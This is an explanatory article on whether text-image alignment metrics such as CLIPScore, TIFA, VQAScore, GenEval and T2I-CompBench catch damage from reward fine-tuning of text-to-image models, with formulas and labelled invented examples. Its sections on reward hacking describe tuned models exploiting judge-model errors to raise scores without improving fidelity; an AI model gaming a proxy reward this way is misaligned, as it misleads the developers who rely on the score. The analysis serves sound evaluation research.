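# Whether text-image alignment metrics can detect degradation caused by reward fine-tuning

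## What is reward fine-tuning, and what would it mean for a metric to detect its damage?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further, for a much shorter time, to produce pictures that get a higher automatic score. This further training is called reward fine-tuning, and the score is called the reward. Some rewards measure how attractive a picture is, and others measure how well it matches the prompt. Training on either kind can make the pictures worse. They may leave out things the prompt asked for, or lose realism, detail and variety.

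Researchers commonly use automatic measures such as CLIPScore, TIFA, VQAScore, GenEval and T2I-CompBench to check that a tuned model still follows its prompts. These are alignment metrics, where "alignment" means only the match between text and image. They are meant to measure prompt fidelity, which is how far an image shows what its prompt asks for, as careful people would judge it. Each metric uses a vision model, called the judge model, to inspect the image. To ask whether such a metric can detect damage, we need to know what the training changes and what would count as detection.

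### From noise to a picture

Most current image models start from random noise and remove it in steps. To train a network to do this, developers mix a real image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$. The network learns to predict the difference $x_1 - x_0$ from the mixture, the time $t$ and a numerical encoding $c$ of the prompt. Its prediction is called the velocity, $v_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This formulation is known as flow matching, and *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it. Older diffusion models differ in the details but follow the same idea.

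To make a new picture, the program begins with pure noise at $t=1$ and moves towards $t=0$:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, v_\theta(x_i, t_i, c)$$

As $t$ shrinks, each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that many of these studies tune, takes 40 steps in Liu and colleagues' default setting. Early steps mostly determine what is in the picture, and later ones fill in fine detail. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over images for any prompt, $p_\theta(x \mid c)$, and reward fine-tuning changes that distribution.

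### What the training maximises

The basic loop is simple. The program samples images for a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, distinguish the "true reward", meaning the vague set of qualities that developers actually want, from the proxy that a computer can calculate. Only the proxy enters the objective:

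$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\, r(x,c) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big) \Big]$$

The term $r(x,c)$ is the reward for image $x$ and prompt $c$, averaged over the tuned model's images. The other term, the KL penalty, compares the tuned model, $p_\theta$, with the original, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, by averaging $\ln(p_\theta / p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the same images. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the tuned model often produces images that the original almost never would. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

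This objective has a known optimum. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, treat many tuning methods as approximations to one target, in which the original distribution gets a new weight for each image:

$$p^{*}(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big)$$

An invented case shows what this does when the reward is slightly wrong. Suppose that for some prompt 60% of the original model's images are faithful and score 0.8, while 39% are plainly unfaithful and score 0.2. The remaining 1% are unfaithful too, but have some quirk that the judge model overrates, and they score 1.0. The formula then gives:

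| | Average score | Faithful images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.57 | 60% |
| Tuned, β = 0.2 | 0.79 | 93% |
| Tuned, β = 0.05 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Tuned, β = 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.3% |

The score rises with each row of the table. Fidelity improves at first and then collapses, because a weak penalty lets the rare overrated images dominate the output. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation shows why a reward that helps under light optimization can do severe damage when optimized harder.

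The KL penalty limits how much the model changes, regardless of the kind of change. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the velocities of the tuned and original networks, so fixing counting and bleaching backgrounds are penalized equally if they move the velocity equally far. The penalty for losing some variety is also fairly small. A model that kept only one tenth of the original's range of images, in their original proportions, would incur a penalty of $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The penalty for collapsing to near-copies of a single image is far larger.

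The original training did not have this gap because the captioned images constrained every aspect of the output at once. McAllister and colleagues point out that during reward fine-tuning, anything the reward does not measure can drift.

### Two ways to raise a reward

Some rewards are differentiable, meaning that we can calculate how much a small change to each pixel would change the score. Reward backpropagation passes this information, called the gradient, back through the denoising steps to update the model's weights. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, note that this method needs comparatively few samples. However, the computer must store intermediate results for every step the gradient passes through, and the gradient can grow out of control as it is multiplied at each step. Many methods therefore pass it through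 only one or a few steps.

Policy-gradient training, the other main route, needs only a number from the reward, so it also works with an object detector's count or a person's verdict. The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, which makes the path to the finished picture partly random. Training then shifts the network towards the random steps that led to high-scoring pictures and away from those that led to low-scoring ones. Flow-GRPO brought this approach to flow-matching models, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) mainly follows it, with one reward for looks and another for the match with the prompt.

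What counts as scoring well? Group-relative methods, of which GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the standard one, answer by comparison. For each prompt the program draws a group of $G$ images, 24 in Flow-GRPO, and converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Images that score above the group's average get a positive advantage and become more likely, and images that score below it become less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on one scale, but it can also give small score gaps the same weight as large ones. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CLIPScore values. A group scoring 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 yields advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342,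 and so does a group scoring 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The gaps in the second group are so small that they may be only error in the judge model, in which case training pushes as hard on that error as it would on a real difference.

In addition, the model can learn only from differences between the images in a group. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with success rates. If the model gets a prompt right with probability $p$, all $G$ images in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For $p = 0.05$ and $G = 24$, this happens in about 29% of groups, and the model learns nothing directly about the missing element from them. It may still learn from other differences in score, such as partial credit for drawing the right objects in the wrong places.

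### What can go wrong in the pictures

Writers often use "reward hacking" for any harm that comes with a rising reward, but the term covers two problems that deserve separate names. In reward hacking proper, the reward rises while the thing it was supposed to measure stays flat or gets worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as optimising an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective. Collateral degradation is the loss of some property that the reward never measured. For example, a model tuned to render lettering may start producing ugly backgrounds, even if its lettering reward is accurate.

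The damage itself takes several forms:

- Ignored prompt content. Zhang and Liu examined a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on a GenEval reward without a KL penalty. Asked for "a white sandwich", it succeeded in 3% of samples, against 28% for the original model, by the count of the detector behind the reward.
- Lost background detail. That same tuned model put every image on the same pale background.
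- Malformed objects. Hong and colleagues show tennis rackets with physically impossible shapes, and a human body merged with a bear's head.
- Oversaturated or flat style. In Hong and colleagues' comparison for the prompt "a photo of a cow", training on HPS, a reward fitted to people's choices between images, led to unnatural colours.
- Near-identical outputs across seeds. Liu and colleagues tuned a model on PickScore, another reward of that type, and without the KL penalty different seeds gave almost the same picture.

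A model loses prompt fidelity whenever it ignores part of the prompt. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case from early work on the backpropagation approach, in which passing the gradient through all the steps soon produced a model that drew the same image for every prompt.

Fidelity is how well a single image matches its prompt, so near-identical outputs are never a loss of fidelity in themselves. If a model produces twenty copies of an image that matches the prompt, all twenty are faithful to it.

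Whether the other defects make an image unfaithful depends on the prompt's wording. A blank background is faithful to "a cup" but not to "a cup on a crowded market stall". Garish colour is a defect of quality unless the prompt names a style, as "a photo of a cow" arguably does. Malformed objects are harder to classify. A bent racket is still recognisably a racket, so most people would probably call the image faithful but bad. But if the prompt asked for a person and a bear, an image of a person fused with a bear is unfaithful because it contains neither.

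### What counts as detection

Suppose someone compares the original and the tuned model on the same prompts, once with an alignment metric and once with careful human judges. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Metric score fell | Metric score held or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt fidelity fell | Detection | Miss |
| Prompt fidelity held or rose | False alarm | Correct all-clear |

The rows refer only to fidelity. If tuning makes every picture garish but leaves its content intact, an alignment metric that stays level gives the correct result for fidelity, though it may be useless for judging whether the model got worse. If the metric drops because the colours changed, that is a false alarm about fidelity, even if a developer finds the warning useful.

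Saying that something "fell" also requires saying by how much and on which prompts. Suppose a benchmark marks each of 500 independent images right or wrong, with a pass rate near 80%. Two runs of the same model could differ by up to about five percentage points through chance alone, so the benchmark cannot reliably detect a smaller loss. An average can also rise while results on some prompts get worse. In the run that lost the white sandwich, the average success rate over 553 prompts rose from 0.51 to 0.92, but the rate on ten prompts dropped by more than 0.1. That outcome belongs in the bottom row of the table for the benchmark as a whole, but in the top row for the sandwich prompt.

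### Three ways a check can fail

A metric may measure a different property from the one that got worse. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. The reward based on an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. This is unsurprising because the detector checks whether objects are present, and making it better at finding them would not help. An image can also score high without following its prompt. Preference rewards, which are fitted to people's choices between images, combine content, layout and finish into one number. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example of an image from a model tuned on one such reward, HPSv3, that scores high while violating the constraints of its prompt.

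A check may also measure the right property badly. Random errors are the milder problem because their effect shrinks as the number of images grows, while systematic errors remain. In an example from Zhang and Liu, the original model drew a purple toy for the prompt "a purple bear". The detector classified it as a teddy bear, which GenEval treats as a separate object, so every sample failed and generating more would not have changed the result.

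Finally, training may have taught the model to produce images that the judge overrates. This can happen even if the judge was accurate before training, because researchers measure its accuracy on ordinary images and training then changes which images it has to score. In the invented example above, the judge overrated only one in a hundred of the original model's images, but at the lowest value of β such images made up nearly the whole output, so the judge was wrong almost every time. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis that backpropagation is more vulnerable to this problem because it has direct access to the reward's gradient, including the gradient of its errors.

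A model can learn to satisfy the judge without making its pictures worse. In Zhang and Liu's test, the model tuned without a KL penalty drew the purple bear as an animal and passed every time. Many people would also have accepted the toy bear that scored zero before tuning. By their standard, the score on that prompt rose to perfect while fidelity did not change.

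## How do the five measures compute their scores?

The five measures differ in how much of the prompt the judge model receives and in how a program converts the model's output into a score. These differences determine which kinds of degradation can change the score.

The five measures date from 2021 to 2024, so the judge models in the original papers are old by now, but the scoring methods are still in use. For example, *RAISE* (2026), which presents a method for refining images without further training, reports results on GenEval's original 553 prompts. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's move from object detectors towards VQA models, which take an image and a question and return an answer with a probability.

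One example can show how the measures differ. Given the prompt "a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow", a model draws a green umbrella and a red cow. The image contains both objects and both colours, but each colour is on the wrong object. Researchers call this a failure of attribute binding. All scores below for this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

### CLIPScore

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) grades captions written for existing photographs. The calculation is the same for grading images generated from text.

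The judge model, CLIP, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used. The other turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions from the web. Its training made the two vectors of a true pair point in similar directions and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To score an image, a program puts the words "A photo depicts" before the text, computes the image vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the text vector $\mathbf{t}$, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

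$$\mathrm{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max\big(\cos(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0\big)$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and most values lay between roughly 0 and 0.4, so they chose the factor 2.5 to stretch the scores to roughly 0 to 1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out that the score can theoretically reach 2.5. Multiplying by 2.5 does not change which of two images scores higher.

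Average scores for different image generators fall in an even narrower band. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) reports averages for several models, with the cosine multiplied by 100 instead of 2.5. They range from 27.3 for the early model minDALL-E to 36.7 for Stable Diffusion XL. Because papers use different scales, the same image could have a CLIPScore of 0.34, 34 or 0.85. Different versions of CLIP also give different cosines, and Hessel and colleagues warn that their factor of 2.5 suits only the version they used, ViT-B/32.

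This version of CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so larger images must be shrunk before it can score them. Shrinking a 1024 by 1024 image cuts its pixel count to about a twentieth and removes much of its fine detail.

Long prompts lose information too. CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and programs usually cut off the rest. If the colour of the cow comes after the cut, it cannot affect the score. *Clipstral* (2026) gives the same limit for MetaCLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, and finds that 95.5% of the captions in DOCCI, a collection of detailed image descriptions, exceed it. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) gives a limit of 64 for SigLIP, a related model.

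Even within the token limit, CLIP does not weigh all text equally. *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that longer captions helped CLIP find the right image, but the improvement slowed sharply after about 20 tokens. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* found that CLIP-like models give more weight to early words and to sentences that summarise the scene. This matters little for a short prompt about an umbrella and a cow, but more for the long prompts that many recent systems create by rewriting a user's request before drawing it. Kamath and colleagues found that these rewritten prompts often run past 77 tokens, although the part cut off tends to describe style more than content.

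Suppose the cosine is 0.33 for the swapped image and 0.34 for a faithful one. The CLIPScore then falls from 0.850 to 0.825. The change is small because CLIP reduces the whole prompt to one vector, which holds little information about which word belongs with which. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) compare CLIP's text network to a "bag of words" that confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP probably confuses them because its training rarely required it to distinguish captions made of the same words.

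CLIP detects missing or wrong objects more easily. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 photographs, each with a true caption and a copy that had one noun phrase changed, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". CLIPScore was higher for the true caption in 87.2% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

### TIFA

Instead of comparing the whole prompt with the whole image, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, split the prompt into questions. The procedure has four steps:

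1. A language model, originally GPT-3, extracts the elements of the prompt, such as objects, colours, numbers and activities. It follows a pattern set by 15 worked examples.
2. For each element, the same model typically writes two questions. One is a yes/no question to which a faithful image should give the answer "yes". The other offers four choices, one of which is the element itself.
3. Another language model, UnifiedQA, answers each question from the prompt alone. If its answers do not match the expected one, the program discards the question.
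4. A VQA model, originally mPLUG-large, answers the remaining questions from the image.

The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. With $N$ questions, expected answers $A_i$ and the VQA model's answers $\hat{A}_i$, this is:

$$\mathrm{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{A}_i = A_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Humans checked 1,000 questions that had passed the filter and found 7 unreasonable.

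Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples, including "A red colored dog", which has questions asking whether this is a dog, what animal is in the picture, whether the dog is red and what colour the dog is. The same approach would give the umbrella-and-cow prompt eight questions, two each about the umbrella, the umbrella's colour, the cow and the cow's colour. For the swapped image, the VQA model should get the four object questions right and the four colour questions wrong, so the score falls from 1.00 to 0.50.

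This works because "Is the umbrella red?" contains both the object and the colour. If the language model had written "Is there anything red in the picture?", the swapped image would have passed. Lin and colleagues give examples of harder prompts that lead to bad questions. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", a similar method called Davidsonian Scene Graph produced the question "is the someone talking on the phone?", which doesn't distinguish between the two people.

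The expected answers also make TIFA vulnerable to a VQA model that answers "yes" too often. TIFA v1.0, the standard set published by Hu and colleagues, has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, and two thirds of the questions are yes/no. A model that always answered "yes" to those and guessed at random on the rest would match about 75% of the expected answers, whatever the images contained. The original VQA model clearly didn't answer this way, since images from AttnGAN, a 2017 generator, scored only 58%. But Lin and colleagues found that the VQA model LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no" in one difficult test.

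### VQAScore

Lin and colleagues went back to a single question. Their program inserts the whole prompt $t$ into a fixed template to make a question $q(t)$: Does this figure show "$t$"? Please answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the VQA model assigns to the answer "Yes" for the image $x$:

$$\mathrm{VQAScore} = P\big(\text{“Yes”} \mid x,\, q(t)\big)$$

Because VQAScore uses the probability of "yes", it can distinguish between two images that both get that answer, one with a probability of 0.60 and the other with 0.95. A tuned model's VQAScore can therefore start falling before any answer changes to "no". However, the probability is not the share of the prompt that the image satisfies, and a low score does not show which part went wrong.

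Lin and colleagues trained a VQA model, CLIP-FlanT5, for this purpose. It passes the image through CLIP's image network and then combines the result with the question in the language model FlanT5. This lets the question influence how the model represents the image. In LLaVA-1.5 and many similar models, the image comes before the question in the sequence, so the question cannot affect how the model represents it. The 77-token limit of CLIP's text network does not apply because the prompt goes through FlanT5 instead.

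Any VQA model that exposes its probabilities can replace CLIP-FlanT5 in computing VQAScore. Kamath and colleagues used two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o. A VQAScore of 0.80 therefore means little unless we know which model produced it. Kamath and colleagues also propose Soft-TIFA, which scores each part of the prompt separately and combines the results.

For the swapped image, the question is whether the figure shows "a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow". A good VQA model would probably answer "no", but with some doubt, because every word of the prompt matches something in the image. Suppose the score falls from 0.92 to 0.30.

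### GenEval

Ghosh and colleagues replaced questions with measurements. They generated 553 prompts from six templates, in which a program filled in the objects, numbers, colours and positions at random:

| Category | Prompts | Example of the form | An image passes if the program finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | the object |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | both objects |
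| Counting | 80 | a photo of four handbags | exactly that number |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | the object in that colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a cat left of a bench | both objects, placed as described |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow | both objects, each in its own colour |

GenEval's main judge model is Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 types of object. For each object it finds, the detector returns a type, a bounding box, an outline and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval accepts detections with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because the detector otherwise tends to report several boxes for the same object.

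To check a colour, the program crops the image to the box around the object and paints everything outside the object's outline grey. CLIP then compares this cutout with short texts such as "a photo of a red umbrella" and "a photo of a green umbrella", one for each of ten colours, and the program picks the closest match. CLIP's difficulty with word order does not matter here because it only has to match one colour to one object. On attribute-binding prompts, removing the surroundings raised agreement with human annotators from 0.01 with the whole image to 0.49, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

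Position is a matter of geometry. If objects A and B have boxes centred at $x_A$ and $x_B$ with widths $w_A$ and $w_B$, then B counts as being to the right of A when:

$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

If two boxes are each 200 pixels wide, one counts as right of the other only if its centre is more than 40 pixels further right. The rules for left, above and below work the same way. Ghosh and colleagues added this margin because people do not see two overlapping objects as side by side.

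Each image then scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. GenEval uses four images per prompt, or 2,212 in total. It averages the scores within each category and then averages the six category results with equal weight. The program also records why an image failed, such as a missing object or a wrong colour.

In the swapped image, the detector finds an umbrella and a cow, but CLIP labels the umbrella green and the cow red, so the image scores 0. A faithful image scores 1, as long as the detector recognises a green cow as a cow.

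The program checks only what the template specifies. An image of three books and two laptops satisfies "a photo of a book and a laptop", because only counting prompts limit the number of objects. No check covers the background, so the pale backgrounds produced by Zhang and Liu's tuned model did not lower its score.

### T2I-CompBench

GenEval's detector can check objects but not textures or actions. *T2I-CompBench* covers more by using a different scorer for each type of prompt. The original version has 6,000 prompts in six categories, according to *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023). Three cover attribute binding (colour, shape and texture), two cover relationships between objects (spatial and non-spatial), and one covers complex compositions. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 8,000 prompts in eight categories by adding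 numeracy (counting) and 3D spatial relationships. Each category has 700 prompts for training and 300 for testing.

| Category | Judge model | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape, texture | BLIP-VQA | probability of "yes" for each noun phrase, multiplied together |
| 2D spatial relations | UniDet, an object detector | positions of the boxes and confidence of the detector |
| Non-spatial relations, such as "holding" or "looking at" | CLIP | CLIPScore |
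| Complex prompts | all of these | average of the CLIPScore, BLIP-VQA and UniDet scores |
| 3D spatial relations (added in ++) | UniDet and a depth estimator | overlap of the boxes and distance from the viewer |
| Numeracy (added in ++) | UniDet | partial credit for objects and for their numbers |

The scorer for attributes splits a prompt into noun phrases and turns each into a short question, such as "a red umbrella?" and "a green cow?". If $q_1, \dots, q_K$ are the questions, the score is:

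$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(\text{“yes”} \mid x,\, q_k\big)$$

Suppose the probabilities for a faithful image are 0.95 and 0.90, so their product is 0.86. For the swapped image, they might be 0.30 and 0.20 rather than near zero, because it still contains an umbrella and something red, and the product is 0.06. In TIFA, one wrong answer among many lowers the score only by that question's share, whereas here one low probability can bring the whole score close to zero. Slight uncertainty about several phrases also lowers the score considerably, since five phrases with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59.

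T2I-CompBench's spatial rule differs from GenEval's. It counts one object as being to the left of another only if their centres are further apart horizontally than vertically and their boxes barely overlap. If a cat's centre is 100 pixels to the left of a bench's centre and 150 pixels above it, and both boxes are 200 pixels wide, GenEval accepts this as "left of", while T2I-CompBench does not. T2I-CompBench also gives a graded score, which, according to *InfSplign* (2025), combines the result for position with the detector's confidence in each object. Tuning could therefore raise the score by making objects easier to detect without improving their placement.

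T2I-CompBench++ counts one object as in front of another if the depth estimator places it nearer to the viewer and the area shared by their two boxes is more than half of the area the boxes cover together. This condition is strict, and a girl standing in front of a much larger horse might not meet it. The numeracy score is more lenient. For a prompt with $n$ types of object, each type that is present earns $1/(2n)$, and a correct count earns another $1/(2n)$. An image with one pear and two knives would score 0.75 for the prompt "one pear and three knives".

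Complex prompts get the average of three scores with very different ranges. If CLIPScore stays in its usual narrow band, the other two scores account for most of the differences between images. Huang and colleagues also tried replacing all the scorers with a single multimodal language model, such as GPT-4V. For attributes, they instructed the model to give 100 points for the right object and attribute, 20 for the right object with the wrong attribute, and 10 for a missing object. They multiply the results across phrases, as with BLIP-VQA, so the swapped image would get 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

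ChatGPT wrote many of the prompts, and some hardly describe a picture. Kamath and colleagues quote one that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate". Lin and colleagues found that 40% of the automatically generated texture prompts use the word "metallic", so a model that got worse at drawing metal would lose far more points than one that got worse at drawing fur.

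### The umbrella and the cow in all five scores

It helps to compare the swapped image with another failure, in which the umbrella is red but the cow is missing altogether:

| Invented scores | Faithful image | Colours swapped | Cow missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| TIFA | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| VQAScore | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| GenEval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T2I-CompBench (BLIP-VQA) | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

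Every score falls for both unfaithful images, but the size of the drop means different things in different measures. CLIPScore falls much more for the missing cow than for the swap. TIFA gives both images the same score because the missing cow, like the swap, makes four of the eight answers wrong (the two about the cow and the two about its colour).

To check a tuned model, we average each measure's scores over many images. Suppose tuning raises the share of swapped images from 10% to 30% and all the others are faithful. GenEval then falls by 0.20, BLIP-VQA by 0.16, VQAScore by 0.12, TIFA by 0.10 and CLIPScore by only 0.005. With enough images we could still measure a drop of 0.005, but a change in style or composition could easily shift CLIPScore by as much in either direction, and we would not know which change we had measured.

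In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the image generators Stable Diffusion XL and IF-XL had nearly the same CLIPScore (36.7 and 36.5), but IF-XL passed 35% of the attribute-binding checks and Stable Diffusion XL passed only 23%.

Lin and colleagues' results on Winoground, a set of test cases made for this kind of error, also fit the pattern. Each case has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one part of the test, a metric succeeds if it gives the right image the higher score for both captions:

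| | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| CLIPScore | 11.5% |
| TIFA (with CLIP-FlanT5) | 19.3% |
| VQAScore (with CLIP-FlanT5) | 57.5% |
| People | 88.5% |

A metric can do worse than guessing here if it often prefers the same image for both captions. TIFA's result suggests that the drop from 1.00 to 0.50 in the invented example depends on a simple prompt with obvious questions. Ties may also hurt TIFA's result, since an image can get only a few different scores when there are few questions.

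All five measures score one image at a time, so a model isn't penalised for producing near-identical images if each one matches its prompt. None of the formulas has a term for realism or fine detail, so defects in these can affect the score only indirectly, for example if a cow is so malformed that the judge model no longer recognises it.

### What a before-and-after check can use

CLIPScore, TIFA and VQAScore work with any prompt. GenEval and T2I-CompBench are benchmarks whose scoring rules are designed for their own prompts. Each GenEval prompt comes with a record of the required objects, numbers, colours and positions, and the program compares the image with this record instead of the prompt's wording. GenEval could not have such a record for "a fox asleep in a library", because it relies on COCO's object labels, which don't include foxes or libraries.

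Suppose a developer tunes a model to draw better lettering on posters and wants to know whether it still follows prompts. With TIFA or VQAScore, the developer can score the model before and after tuning on the prompts that its users write. GenEval only tests whether the model can draw common objects with the right numbers, colours and positions, so it would miss a loss in other abilities.

Benchmarks let researchers compare their results with other people's. Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval's overall score varies by chance by about 0.01 to 0.02 between seeds, so a fall of 0.01 is not evidence of damage. Comparisons between papers need care because a paper may use a benchmark's name when it reports only part of it. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which tests models after reinforcement learning, reports results only for the complex prompts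 in T2I-CompBench, while *InfSplign* uses only the 2D spatial ones.

For any of the measures, the developer should change only the image generator between the two runs and keep the prompts, seeds and judge model version the same. TIFA also needs the same questions in both runs. A language model might write different ones the second time, which TIFA v1.0 avoids by storing its questions. If the system rewrites prompts before generating images, the developer should score the images against the user's original words, since a faulty rewrite could otherwise hide a missing object.

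The measures share parts, so using several of them gives less protection against error than it seems to. CLIPScore, the CLIP-FlanT5 version of VQAScore, GenEval's colour check and two of T2I-CompBench's scorers all use CLIP's image network. If tuning produces images that this network encodes inaccurately, several of these scores could be wrong in the same direction.

The same concern applies when a measure supplies the reward. Huang and colleagues used T2I-CompBench's scorers to select well-matched images and then tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on them. Testing on the 300 prompts kept out of training shows whether the improvement carries over to new prompts, but the test still uses the scorers that selected the training images. Huang and colleagues therefore tuned another version on images selected with different scorers. For colours, shapes and textures, they used Grounded-SAM, a model that outlines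 the objects named in a text, and kept BLIP-VQA for the test.

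## How closely do the scores match human judgments?

To test a metric, researchers collect images, ask people how well each one matches its prompt, and compare the answers with the metric's scores. Most studies mix images from several general-purpose models, so they show how accurate the metrics are on ordinary images. This accuracy is a baseline for studying what happens after reward fine-tuning.

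### Three measures of agreement

The most common measure is correlation. Spearman's correlation ranks the images once by human rating and once by score, then measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line.

Researchers usually calculate correlations with human judgments over many prompts, so the correlations partly reflect how hard each prompt is. Ross, Hall and colleagues found in *What makes a good metric?* (2024) that TIFA scores fell as the number of questions about a prompt rose, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.97 on COCO captions. Such differences between prompts can raise a metric's correlation with human judgments, but they don't help when we compare two models on the same prompts.

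Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem. It measures how often, given two images made from the same prompt, the metric gives the higher score to the one people prefer. However, it doesn't measure the size of the difference, and it depends on how the researchers treat ties.

AUROC is the chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People must first label each image correct or incorrect. AUROC treats an image with one wrong colour as just as incorrect as an image of something else.

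None of these measures shows whether a metric treats two models alike. Suppose a metric gives faithful images an average score of 0.80 and unfaithful ones 0.60, with a normal spread (standard deviation 0.10) in each group. Its AUROC is 0.92, which is very good. Now we use it on three invented models:

| Model | Faithful images | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 0.660 |
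| Original model | 80% | 0.760 |
| Tuned model | 77% | 0.754 |
| Tuned model, if the metric overrates its style by 0.01 | 77% | 0.764 |

With 500 independent images per model, the metric would almost always rank the original model above the older one. But in about 23% of tests, the tuned model would score higher than the original by chance, even though it is worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 7,300 images per model.

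In the last row, more images would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The AUROC on the tuned model's images would still be 0.92, because adding 0.01 to every score doesn't change their order.

### How stable are small differences?

Real metrics have similar trouble with small differences. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) argue that a sound evaluation needs robustness and significance as well as agreement with people. Robustness means that neither the random seed nor an invisible change to an image should alter the outcome, and significance means that a higher score should indicate a model that really does better.

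Zhang and Wan generated images for 1,000 COCO prompts with four models and three seeds. VQAScore ranked the models in the same order with every seed. CLIPScore and DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph, a method similar to TIFA) each swapped two models with one seed. Such swaps would occur by chance between models with nearly equal scores, but Zhang and Wan consider them a reason to distrust both metrics.

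More worryingly, PixArt-Sigma and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 had nearly equal CLIPScores at one seed (25.78 and 25.76), while their VQAScores differed by almost 11 points on a scale of 100. The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show which metric was right.

Zhang and Wan also added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, which nobody can see:

| | Average change in score | Largest change |
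|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| DSG | 3.09 | 50.00 |

For comparison, the average CLIPScores of Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5 differed by at most 0.23. If scores rise for some images and fall for others, the changes mostly cancel out in an average. But tuning could make every image slightly brighter or smoother, and the errors might then all go in the same direction.

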